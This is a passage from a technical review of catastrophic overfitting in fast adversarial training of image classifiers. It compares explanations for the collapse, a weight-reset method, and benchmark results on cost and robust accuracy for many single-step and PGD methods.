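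The order of events gives some support to the first two views. In the FGSM run in *SORA*, gradient alignment began to fall shortly before the FGSM and PGD accuracies diverged. Just before a collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around the image and its FGSM example, creating a non-linear region that the network still classifies correctly. The region then grows until part of it is misclassified. But ELLE's measure of non-linearity changed later than gradient alignment, so how early the warning comes depends on how linearity is measured.

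### One filter out of four

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It has one convolutional layer with four 3×3 filters, followed by ReLU units and a fully connected layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 10/255. Around epoch 6, the loss under PGD rose about tenfold while the loss under FGSM fell.

After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights and the weights that carry its output forward grew much larger, while the other filters' weights did not. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

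The ReLU units explain how one filter can do this. In a network with a single filter, the gradient depends on which of the filter's units are on. If all units have equal outgoing weights, the alignment between an image and a noisy copy is

$$\cos=\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{image}}\;n_{\text{noisy}}}}$$

where the counts are the units that are on for both, for the image and for the noisy copy. The Laplace filter's units are mostly off for a normal image, but weak random noise switches on nearly half of them. With 100 units, of which 2 are on for the image, 50 for the noisy copy and 1 for both, the alignment is 1/√100, or 0.1.

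Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that a one-layer network with random initial weights and very many filters and image patches has an alignment of at least 0.5, and close to 1 at small radii. Their ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 before training. This high initial alignment explains why FGSM training works at first, so training produces the misalignment.

The experiment shows which filter made this network's loss non-linear, but not why training produced such a filter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

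Their other argument is that penalizing non-linearity prevents the collapse, as GradAlign and ELLE do in most settings. By the inequality above, any penalty that keeps the loss linear must prevent the collapse, so this success doesn't show that non-linearity came first. The penalty can also fail. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three GradAlign runs on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 that all ended with zero robust accuracy, although the original GradAlign runs at this radius did not collapse. The linearity error must have become large in the failed runs, so the penalty was either too weak or missed the places where the loss was non-linear.

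### Robustness without aligned gradients

In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar and Selvam (2022) argue that high linearity is probably sufficient to prevent a collapse but not necessary. They used FGSM at 16/255 to train four versions of a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10: one without a penalty, one with GradAlign, one with a penalty that pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonality, and one with both penalties. They tracked gradient alignment and accuracy on 1,000 test images under a ten-step PGD attack.

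Robust accuracy did not decline with GradAlign. Without it, alignment fell considerably while robust accuracy was still rising. Robust accuracy later declined and then recovered, even though alignment was almost zero by then. In the run without any penalty, the decline and recovery happened between epochs 20 and 60.

If these measurements are right, losing linearity isn't enough to cause a collapse. But the evidence is weak, because the paper is two pages long and tests only one small network, which Sivashankar and Selvam chose because they lacked the computing power for a ResNet-18. A ten-step attack is also least reliable when the loss is strongly non-linear, so the apparent recovery could be due to gradient masking. They ran no stronger attack to check.

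Gradient alignment may also be the wrong measure of linearity. It can be close to zero where the loss is almost flat and therefore nearly linear, as in the GradAlign runs where the model ended up giving every input the same answer.

### Patterns that induce a collapse

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reviews earlier explanations, including a distorted decision boundary, and concludes that the cause of the collapse remains unclear. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data and tested their idea by deliberately causing collapses.

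They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own coarse pattern of light and dark areas and added it to every image of that class, moving each pixel value up or down by an amount β. They then trained with FGSM at radii of 4/255 and 6/255, at which training on the original images doesn't collapse. When β was much smaller than the radius, the network didn't use the patterns and training went as usual. When β was much larger, the network classified images by their patterns alone and was robust, because the attacker couldn't hide them. When β was close to the radius, robust accuracy fell to zero.

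With β at 8/255 and a radius of 6/255, for example, the attacker can weaken a pattern to 2/255 but can't erase it. The photograph's light and shade can easily hide what remains, so a robust network has to combine the pattern with the photograph's content. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested each network on images without patterns and on images with another class's pattern to see which information it used. The PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the photograph. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, after which it relied only on the patterns, like a network trained without any attack.

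They also measured the curvature of the loss as the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. Before epoch 8, curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but surged under FGSM, ending 100 times higher. Curvature followed the same course when FGSM training collapsed on unmodified CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

In a control experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether combining the two kinds of information increases the loss's curvature. They removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, so that a linear classifier could use the patterns without interference. Training did not collapse at any combination of β and radius they had tried before, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD.

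They conclude that non-linearity is an intermediate step in the collapse. The network becomes more non-linear to combine easy but fragile features with harder, robust ones. The added curvature makes FGSM's examples harmless, so training no longer pushes the network to be robust, and it goes back to using the easy features alone.

The results of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues match both predictions of the chain view. GradAlign and N-FGSM could prevent the collapse on the modified images, though some values of β required stronger settings. Removing fine detail from the original CIFAR-10 images also prevented the collapse at 8/255 without any penalty. FGSM training then reached 47.0% robust accuracy instead of zero, close to the 49.7% that PGD training reached on the same images. At 16/255, FGSM training still collapsed on the filtered images, so fine detail can't be the only trigger.

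The experiments show that features of the data can cause a collapse. The added patterns induced collapses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and higher-resolution images. The similar curvature curves and the filtering result suggest, but don't establish, that natural features cause the usual collapses.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even PGD failed to find adversarial examples after an induced collapse, but AutoAttack found them. This is another reason to doubt the recovery that Sivashankar and Selvam measured with ten PGD steps.

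### Concentrated gradients, shared features and triggers

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* hypothesizes that training collapses when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixel values and the perturbation has an ℓ∞ limit. It measures concentration by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², roughly the number of pixel values where the gradient is large. Even if nearly all of the gradient is in 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, FGSM moves almost every value by the full radius.

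The evidence is that a wide network collapsed under FGSM training at 8/255, but not in single-step training that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 32/255. But the FGSM perturbations were about 14 times as long, so the loss could deviate much more from linear along them, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of concentration from that of length. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also induced collapses with perturbations limited by Euclidean length, so the ℓ∞ limit isn't essential.

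In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) point to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They measured how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked images, then added up the similarities between classes. In multi-step training at 8/255, the total peaked at 25.6 and fell to 9.0 by the last epoch, as robust accuracy declined from 47.8% to 42.5%. After a single-step run collapsed, the total was only 2.1.

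Wei and colleagues infer that forgetting shared features is a mechanism of the collapse, but their test is observational. They examined the single-step run at epoch 10, at its most robust point, and after the collapse. These checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the forgetting or the collapse came first. The low total could easily be a consequence of the collapse. Once FGSM's examples no longer fool the network, it is effectively training on ordinary images, and networks trained on ordinary images also make little use of shared features.

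Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by adding a small pattern, or trigger, to training images. In their account, FGSM perturbations contain weak triggers that reveal the correct class, much as in the label-information account behind LIET. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 in several ways:

- They added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation of its class. Single-step training with a random start then ended with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero.
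- They fine-tuned collapsed networks on unaltered images for one epoch, a standard way of removing backdoors, and then resumed adversarial training. All three runs ended with some robustness, at 15.1% on average, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to recur.
- They found that collapsed networks have a few weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing only these outliers kept all three runs stable, with 15.7% robust accuracy.

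The first test is hard to interpret. The published penalty uses gradient signs, whose derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the code presumably uses a smoother substitute. That substitute might also reduce curvature. Another measurement fits the trigger account poorly. Perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct in a healthy network but overlapped completely after the collapse. Class-specific triggers should have kept them distinct. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

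The outlier result is also consistent with lost linearity causing the collapse. In the four-filter network, the filter that destroyed linearity had also grown larger than the others, and limiting unusually large weights limits how sharply the loss can curve.

### A drift that the training loss barely registers

All these accounts describe what a collapsed network does with images. An earlier paper, *ZeroGrad* (2021), examined the weight updates in FGSM training instead and suggested clipping them. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracks the weights through the collapse and asks why training doesn't reverse their drift.

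Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. After each update, the new average is 99.95% the old average and 0.05% the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs. Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. In a rerun with checkpoints every 25 batches, the drop took about 75 batches.

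Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

At each point, Pan generated new FGSM examples and measured the training loss on them. Along all 12 such paths, the loss stayed within 7.5% of its level. Along the six paths that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy, mostly in the last third or so of the path. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end. Gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss, so it gives the weights almost no push back along such a flat path.

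The figure of 7.5% probably makes the path look flatter than it is. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing, which spreads part of each label evenly over all classes. With a smoothing of 0.4 and ten classes, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, and a network that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of 2.30. If Pan measured the loss with these smoothed labels, a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of the difference between those two values.

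In measurements taken every 50 batches, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. This decline gave warning of the collapse, but none of the per-epoch statistics that Pan tried did so reliably. After the decline, the network had a robust accuracy of 86% against a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, but PGD-10 broke it. Developers who monitor training with such a weak attack would therefore miss the collapse.

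The collapse affected some images earlier than others. About 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The earliest tended to be those for which the correct class had the smallest lead over the other classes. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order.

### Resetting the weights to their average

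Because the averaged weights stay robust for longer, Pan proposes resetting the model to them when a collapse begins. After each epoch, the developer measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value so far, the running average replaces the current weights. A run may have at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

The threshold comes from earlier runs, in which accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value during healthy training but dropped by at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse. The margin for error is small. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

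Pan applied the reset to a new single-step method rather than to plain FGSM. This method adds two penalties to the clean loss, one adapted from FGSM-PGI and one from NuAT. Both penalize the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four runs collapsed with them. The runs with resets had an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack, practically the same as multi-step training with weight averaging (50.49%).

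These totals include little direct evidence for the reset, because only one of the four runs triggered it. Another random seed collapsed without the safeguard but not with it, even though no reset took place, so chance must have played a part. Pan acknowledges that extra measurements change the random numbers and thus which runs collapse, and that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. No main run on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet triggered the reset, so the good results there come from the base method.

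Controls on the seed that needed rescuing are more convincing. Resetting the weights at a fixed epoch, without any detection, also rescued the run, which finished at 50.0% accuracy. Changing the training loss at detection instead of resetting the weights did not rescue it, and the run finished at 7.1%.

The method doesn't fix plain FGSM training, where it reached only 38.3%, about the same as the averaged weights without it. Pan's explanation is that the weights drift steadily in one direction under plain FGSM, and the average follows them with a delay. Each reset then returns the network to slightly worse weights, and the same drift resumes. One such run, with no cap on resets, had 68 in 100 epochs. According to Pan, the drift in the base method has no preferred direction, so the average stays in the robust region.

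Pan's mathematical argument for this difference has a gap. It assumes both that the displacement of the weights is stationary and that it grows with time. If the weights follow an unbiased random walk, their average also drifts, with about a third of the variance, so averaging delays the drift instead of cancelling it. In published training curves for 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and stayed robust until the end of training in the other seven.

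### One event, described in weights and in pixels

Pan's account doesn't replace the linearity account, because a drift can remove robustness without raising the training loss only if it makes the loss non-linear in the pixels. Plain FGSM training measures the loss at FGSM examples. If the loss were linear in the box, those examples would have the highest loss there, and the training loss would rise as robustness disappeared. Along Pan's paths, the worst-case loss rises while the FGSM loss hardly changes. By the inequality above, the linearity error must then be at least half of the resulting gap between the two losses.

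Pan's warning signal is also closely related to linearity. Pan essentially tracked the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion found to be very highly correlated with gradient alignment. The signal's decline over 200 to 300 batches is therefore probably the loss of linearity, recorded in finer detail than before.

The weight-space view helps explain why training doesn't recover by itself, but it explains less well why the weights leave the robust region. Pan describes the weights as wandering off a plateau, but also reports that they drift in a steady direction in plain FGSM training, where the measurements were made. That direction must have a cause, and the experiments with added patterns suggest it may be that relying on easy features lowers the training loss as soon as FGSM's examples stop being harmful.

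If this explanation is right, the training loss should fall during a collapse. It did in the four-filter network, but Pan found no improvement at the collapsed end of the paths. So it is still unclear whether training pushes the network into a collapse or merely fails to prevent one.

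## Cost and robustness under equal conditions

Whether or not the cause of the collapse is known, developers choosing a training method need to know how much robustness each one gives for a given amount of computation. This is hard to compare from the papers that introduce the methods, because nearly every paper uses its own set-up.

### Why results from different papers can't be pooled

GradAlign was about 2.5 points less accurate than multi-step training in three studies that tested both under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 44.7% for GradAlign and 47.0% for multi-step training, You and Lee measured 45.8% and 48.3%, and Pan and Yao measured 48.0% and 50.5%. Comparing figures from different studies can reverse the ranking, since Pan and Yao's result for GradAlign is a point higher than Abad Rocamora and colleagues' result for multi-step training.

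Differences in set-up easily cause shifts of this size. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a smoother activation function alone improved adversarial training by almost three points. Training schedules differ even within a single paper. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained most of their CIFAR-10 networks for 30 epochs but used 96 for free adversarial training, which needed that many to reach comparable results.

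Training times are hard to compare across papers because they were measured on different hardware. Andriushchenko and Flammarion timed GradAlign on an Nvidia V100 GPU, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the newer A100, and Qin and colleagues timed LLR on 128 of Google's TPU cores.

Which method is more robust can depend on the attack. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, LIET beats multi-step training with weight averaging by 1.8 points under a 50-step PGD attack but loses to it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack.

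Robust accuracy also means little without clean accuracy, because a developer can often raise one by lowering the other. When De Jorge and colleagues trained GradAlign at a radius of 12/255 and tested it at 8/255, its robust accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.3%. Reporting only the robust accuracy could make this look like an improvement.

### One codebase for 21 methods

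Pan and Yao built their benchmark to remove these differences. They rewrote 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in a single codebase, and used each to train the same networks on the same schedule. The network was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. No method could use extra or synthetic images, which many leading RobustBench models rely on.

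Each run lasts 100 epochs, with a learning rate that rises and then falls. Every method uses label smoothing, and every method except one of the two PGD versions also uses weight averaging. After each epoch, the code attacks 1,000 held-out images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) with PGD-10 and keeps the checkpoint that scores best. Pan, who later reused the protocol, gives the perturbation radius as 8/255.

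Pan and Yao trained three networks per method and dataset. They tested the networks with PGD, AutoAttack and CR Attack, a newer attack that usually agrees with AutoAttack to within about 0.1 points. They also recorded total training time and peak memory use. Accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over the three runs, was:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
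| PGD, no weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
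| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |

Training time in seconds and peak memory in gigabytes were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no weight averaging | 6,954 s, 1.30 GB | 6,724 s, 1.31 GB | 28,575 s, 4.47 GB |
| PGD, weight averaging | 7,027 s, 1.39 GB | 7,015 s, 1.39 GB | 28,573 s, 4.56 GB |
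| FGSM | 1,996 s, 1.39 GB | 2,072 s, 1.39 GB | 8,109 s, 4.56 GB |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s, 2.01 GB | 5,613 s, 2.01 GB | 35,944 s, 6.76 GB |
| ELLE | 2,943 s, 2.50 GB | 2,935 s, 2.51 GB | 19,270 s, 8.85 GB |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s, 1.39 GB | 2,063 s, 1.39 GB | 8,163 s, 4.56 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 s, 2.54 GB | 2,657 s, 2.52 GB | 11,200 s, 18.57 GB |
| NuAT | 2,937 s, 1.90 GB | 3,092 s, 1.90 GB | 15,309 s, 6.58 GB |
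| LIET | 2,605 s, 1.40 GB | 2,344 s, 1.40 GB | 11,463 s, 4.61 GB |

### Linearity penalties do poorly at the standard radius

GradAlign has no consistent advantage over N-FGSM, which has no linearity penalty. The two are practically tied on CIFAR-10. GradAlign is half a point ahead on CIFAR-100 and almost a point behind on Tiny-ImageNet. It took 2.9 times as long to train on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet.

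On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign also took 26% longer than PGD with weight averaging and was 1.9 points less robust. A developer training on those images would therefore have no reason to use GradAlign, which was meant to be a faster replacement for PGD.

ELLE did better than GradAlign on Tiny-ImageNet, reaching 18.8% robust accuracy in about half of GradAlign's time. N-FGSM reached the same accuracy in less than half of ELLE's time. On CIFAR-10, ELLE's three runs differed so much that their average is a poor measure of the method's performance.

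At this radius, LIET and FGSM-PGI, which use output penalties, were each faster and more robust on all three datasets than both methods that use an explicit linearity penalty.

Even so, these methods don't beat the linearity penalties on every measure. FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as N-FGSM, because it stores a perturbation for every training image. A single copy of these perturbations takes about 4.8 GB, so the code presumably keeps several arrays of that size. LIET uses hardly any extra memory, but on CIFAR-100 it classified only 50.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 54.6% for GradAlign and 57.6% for PGD with weight averaging.

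FGSM-RS-CS, a random-start method designed to make training converge more smoothly, was the best choice on the CIFAR datasets for a developer with very little computing time. It reached 48.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1,824 seconds and 26.2% on CIFAR-100 in 1,878 seconds. On both datasets, it had higher robust accuracy than N-FGSM and took slightly less time.

### Counted passes and measured time

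The benchmark lets readers check how well the number of forward-backward passes predicts training time. The table compares each method with plain FGSM training, which needs two passes per batch.

| Training | Predicted from passes | Measured, CIFAR-10 | Measured, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| ELLE | 2.5 | 1.47 | 2.38 |
| GradAlign | 2.5 | 2.81 | 4.43 |
| PGD-7 | 4.0 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
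| PGD-10 | 5.5 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

PGD has two rows because Pan and Yao don't report how many steps their PGD training uses. Its measured training time, 3.5 times that of FGSM training, fits seven steps better than ten. Running the image forward, computing gradients back to the pixels, and computing gradients for the weights each take roughly the same time, and the attack steps can skip the weight gradients. Seven attack steps and a weight update would then take 3.4 times as long as FGSM training, while ten steps and an update would take 4.6 times as long.

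De Jorge and colleagues say PGD-10 takes ten times as much computation as N-FGSM, which is true of the attack alone. In the benchmark, PGD training with weight averaging took 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM.

ELLE's three extra points can be processed in parallel, so they add less training time when the processor has idle capacity. Small CIFAR images probably leave part of the processor idle, and the extra points add only 47% to FGSM's training time. On Tiny-ImageNet there is less idle capacity, and the ratio of ELLE's training time to FGSM's rises to 2.4, almost what the number of passes predicts. PGD's steps must run one after another and can't use idle capacity in this way, so its ratio to FGSM is the same on both datasets.

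PGD runs its steps sequentially, so each step can reuse the memory of the previous one. Its peak memory use is therefore the same as N-FGSM's, while ELLE's is almost twice as high.

GradAlign is slower than expected from its pass count, especially on the larger images. The count equates double backpropagation with two ordinary passes, but the second differentiation uses less common operations, which software libraries probably optimize less. The threefold slowdown that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured on small images is therefore an underestimate for larger ones.

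Small differences in the measured times do not reflect differences in the amount of computation required. Plain FGSM took slightly longer than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, although N-FGSM performs the same steps and also adds noise. LIET took 10% less time on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number of images of the same size.

### What it means to match PGD

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods "can match or surpass PGD-AT robustness" with much less computation. Whether this is true depends on the PGD baseline. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods score higher than PGD without weight averaging, but none scores higher than PGD with it. On CIFAR-100, PGD with weight averaging beats every fast method. On Tiny-ImageNet, only LIET beats it, by 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

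PGD with weight averaging is the fair baseline because every fast method in the benchmark also uses averaging. On CIFAR-10, averaging adds about 1% to PGD's training time and raises its robust accuracy by 6.2 points. The benchmark's PGD without averaging is also weak compared with PGD training elsewhere. Abad Rocamora and colleagues got 47.0% from PGD-10 on a similar network after 30 epochs, which is 2.6 points more than the benchmark's version without averaging reached after 100.

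On CIFAR-10, the best fast methods (NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI) come within 0.6 points of the stronger baseline's robust accuracy and take 37% to 42% of its training time. Their clean accuracy is one to three points lower.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, however. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI add an output penalty to the training loss, but the standard PGD baseline doesn't. Similar changes to the loss also help multi-step training, as You and Lee found when they added their quadratic bound to PGD-10. The benchmark includes neither PGD with an output penalty nor TRADES. Like the PGD baseline, N-FGSM has no output penalty, so it gives a cleaner comparison between one step and several. It is 2.7 points behind PGD on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet.

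The benchmark also gives every method the same number of epochs rather than the same amount of computation. In half an hour, a developer could run N-FGSM for 100 epochs or PGD for about 30. Thirty epochs might be enough for PGD to compete. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' 30-epoch networks came within a percentage point of the 47.8% that N-FGSM reached in the benchmark, but the two set-ups differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

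Pan's newer single-step method, which resets the weights to their average when robustness drops, reportedly did slightly better under AutoAttack than PGD with weight averaging. It reached 27.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.9% for PGD, and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 19.8%. A run on CIFAR-10 takes 1.05 hours, while PGD takes about two.

But Pan tuned the new method separately for each dataset and took the baselines' results from the benchmark unchanged. On CIFAR-100, the tuning raised the method's robust accuracy from 26.1% to 27.2%, a gain about four times as large as its final lead over PGD. Pan compared the settings by their accuracy under AutoAttack, apparently on the test images, which would make the result slightly optimistic.

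### Conditions that are equal but not neutral

Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing can't favour any method because every fast method uses both. This is doubtful for weight averaging, which helps most where training is unstable. Plain FGSM training normally ends with no robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, yet it has 37.3% robust accuracy in the benchmark, with very little variation between runs.

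The benchmark gets this figure by combining the averaged weights with the best checkpoint from the whole run. On CIFAR-10, the averaged weights usually did not collapse in the 11 cases where Pan found a collapse among the benchmark's 63 runs. On CIFAR-100, however, they collapsed in all nine cases that Pan could identify, 1 to 29 epochs after the unaveraged weights.

The scores fairly reflect the protection a developer would get by following the same procedure, but they are a poor measure of how stable each method is. A run that collapses at epoch 20 and one that improves until epoch 100 can have similar scores, although the first wasted 80 epochs. Stopping early also lowers clean accuracy, which was only 69.2% for plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.4% for PGD with weight averaging.

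A method can also have poor settings under equal conditions. Pan and Yao report that the methods' relative rankings are broadly the same across datasets, but NuAT went from the best fast method on CIFAR-10 to the worst of those they list on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan's later experiments suggest that the strength of NuAT's penalty caused this drop. Pan's method includes the same type of penalty, and on CIFAR-100 it reached 11.2% with a penalty weight of 4 and 26.1% with a weight of 1.

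The linearity methods may have had similar problems. De Jorge and colleagues had to triple GradAlign's λ for long training. ELLE penalizes a squared difference between losses, so changing the scale of the loss, for example through label smoothing, can change which λ works best. Pan and Yao keep each method's settings in configuration files and don't describe tuning them.

Pan may also have a conflict of interest, as the first author of the benchmark and the designer of LIET, three related methods in the comparison and CR Attack. The code is public, so others can check the results. The linearity penalties' weak results don't depend on Pan's methods, because FGSM-PGI, which Jia and colleagues designed, also beats both penalties.

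The benchmark is limited to networks with about 11 million parameters, images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and a single perturbation radius. It also leaves out LLR, the method that achieved the fivefold speed-up on ImageNet.

### How the ranking might change at larger radii

The 30-epoch CIFAR-10 comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues covers several of the same methods at radii up to 26/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

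| Radius | GradAlign | ELLE-A | N-FGSM | N-FGSM + ELLE-A | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| 8/255 | 44.7% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 47.0% |
| 12/255 | 28.6% | 28.2% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 33.6% |
| 18/255 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 16.6% | 16.4% | 21.3% |
| 26/255 | 10.0% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 14.4% |

At 4/255 the choice of method hardly affects robustness, so the fastest one is best. PGD-10's extra computation becomes more worthwhile as the radius grows, because its lead over N-FGSM increases from half a point at 4/255 to 4.7 points at 18/255. De Jorge and colleagues saw the same trend and suggest that a larger box contains many more possible perturbations, which more steps can explore better.

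PGD-10 training can also be unstable at large radii. At 20/255, its robust accuracy averaged 13.6% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, as would happen if one of three runs lost most of its robustness.

The methods that lead the benchmark could lose the most robustness at larger radii. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, NuAT and GAT lost nearly all their robustness at 16/255. Adding ELLE-A to GAT at that radius raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 13.8%, still well below N-FGSM's 20.6%. LIET and FGSM-PGI use output penalties, as NuAT and GAT do, so their good results at 8/255 are weak evidence of how they would do at 16/255.

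Linearity penalties help more when noise alone no longer keeps training stable. On CIFAR-10 at 26/255, N-FGSM reached 3.3% robust accuracy on a wide network, and adding ELLE-A raised this to 12.2%, compared with 14.6% for PGD-10. On SVHN at 12/255, adding ELLE-A raised N-FGSM from 21.2% to 26.4%. On ImageNet, it improved N-FGSM by 1.3 points at 8/255, about as much as results varied between runs, and made it 2.3 points less robust at 2/255.

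Long schedules favour the penalties as well. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and attacked them with PGD-20:

| Radius | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| 26/255 | 0.0% | 14.3% |

N-FGSM does better than ELLE at the benchmark's radius, but ELLE is five points ahead at 16/255, and only ELLE has any robustness left at 26/255. With a smaller network on SVHN, N-FGSM already collapsed at 8/255 on the long schedule. GradAlign with its default settings also collapsed at several radii, including 8/255, on another 200-epoch schedule for CIFAR-10.

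Clean accuracy also falls at the largest radii, so it is unclear how much a developer gains from stability there. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute both the drop in clean accuracy and the collapse mainly to images that the network classifies with low confidence. They propose adjusting the size of the perturbation to the network's confidence in each image. Multi-step training also loses clean accuracy. At 26/255, the networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with PGD-10 classified only 34.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

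## Whether the measured robustness is real

A high robust accuracy can come from gradient masking instead of robustness. This is a greater concern for fast methods than for PGD training, because a short search for adversarial examples is easier to thwart than a long one.

### How a network can fool a single step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that single-step training has two very different kinds of perfect solution:

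$$\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\approx\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx0\qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\approx0\ll\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)$$

The network on the left is robust. The network on the right has a loss that curves so that FGSM steps to a harmless point. Training measures the loss only at the FGSM example, so both networks get the same score. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

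They found the second kind of solution in an ImageNet network that two of them had earlier helped to train on single-step examples. The average cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary network of the same design. The gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, so the loss was curved rather than flat. Single-step examples computed on this network were also weaker against other networks. An undefended network misclassified 31% of them, compared with 39% of the examples computed on the ordinary network. Training had therefore weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to its examples.

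*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that this masking develops during training and that sharp curvature appears close to the images only in the later stages.

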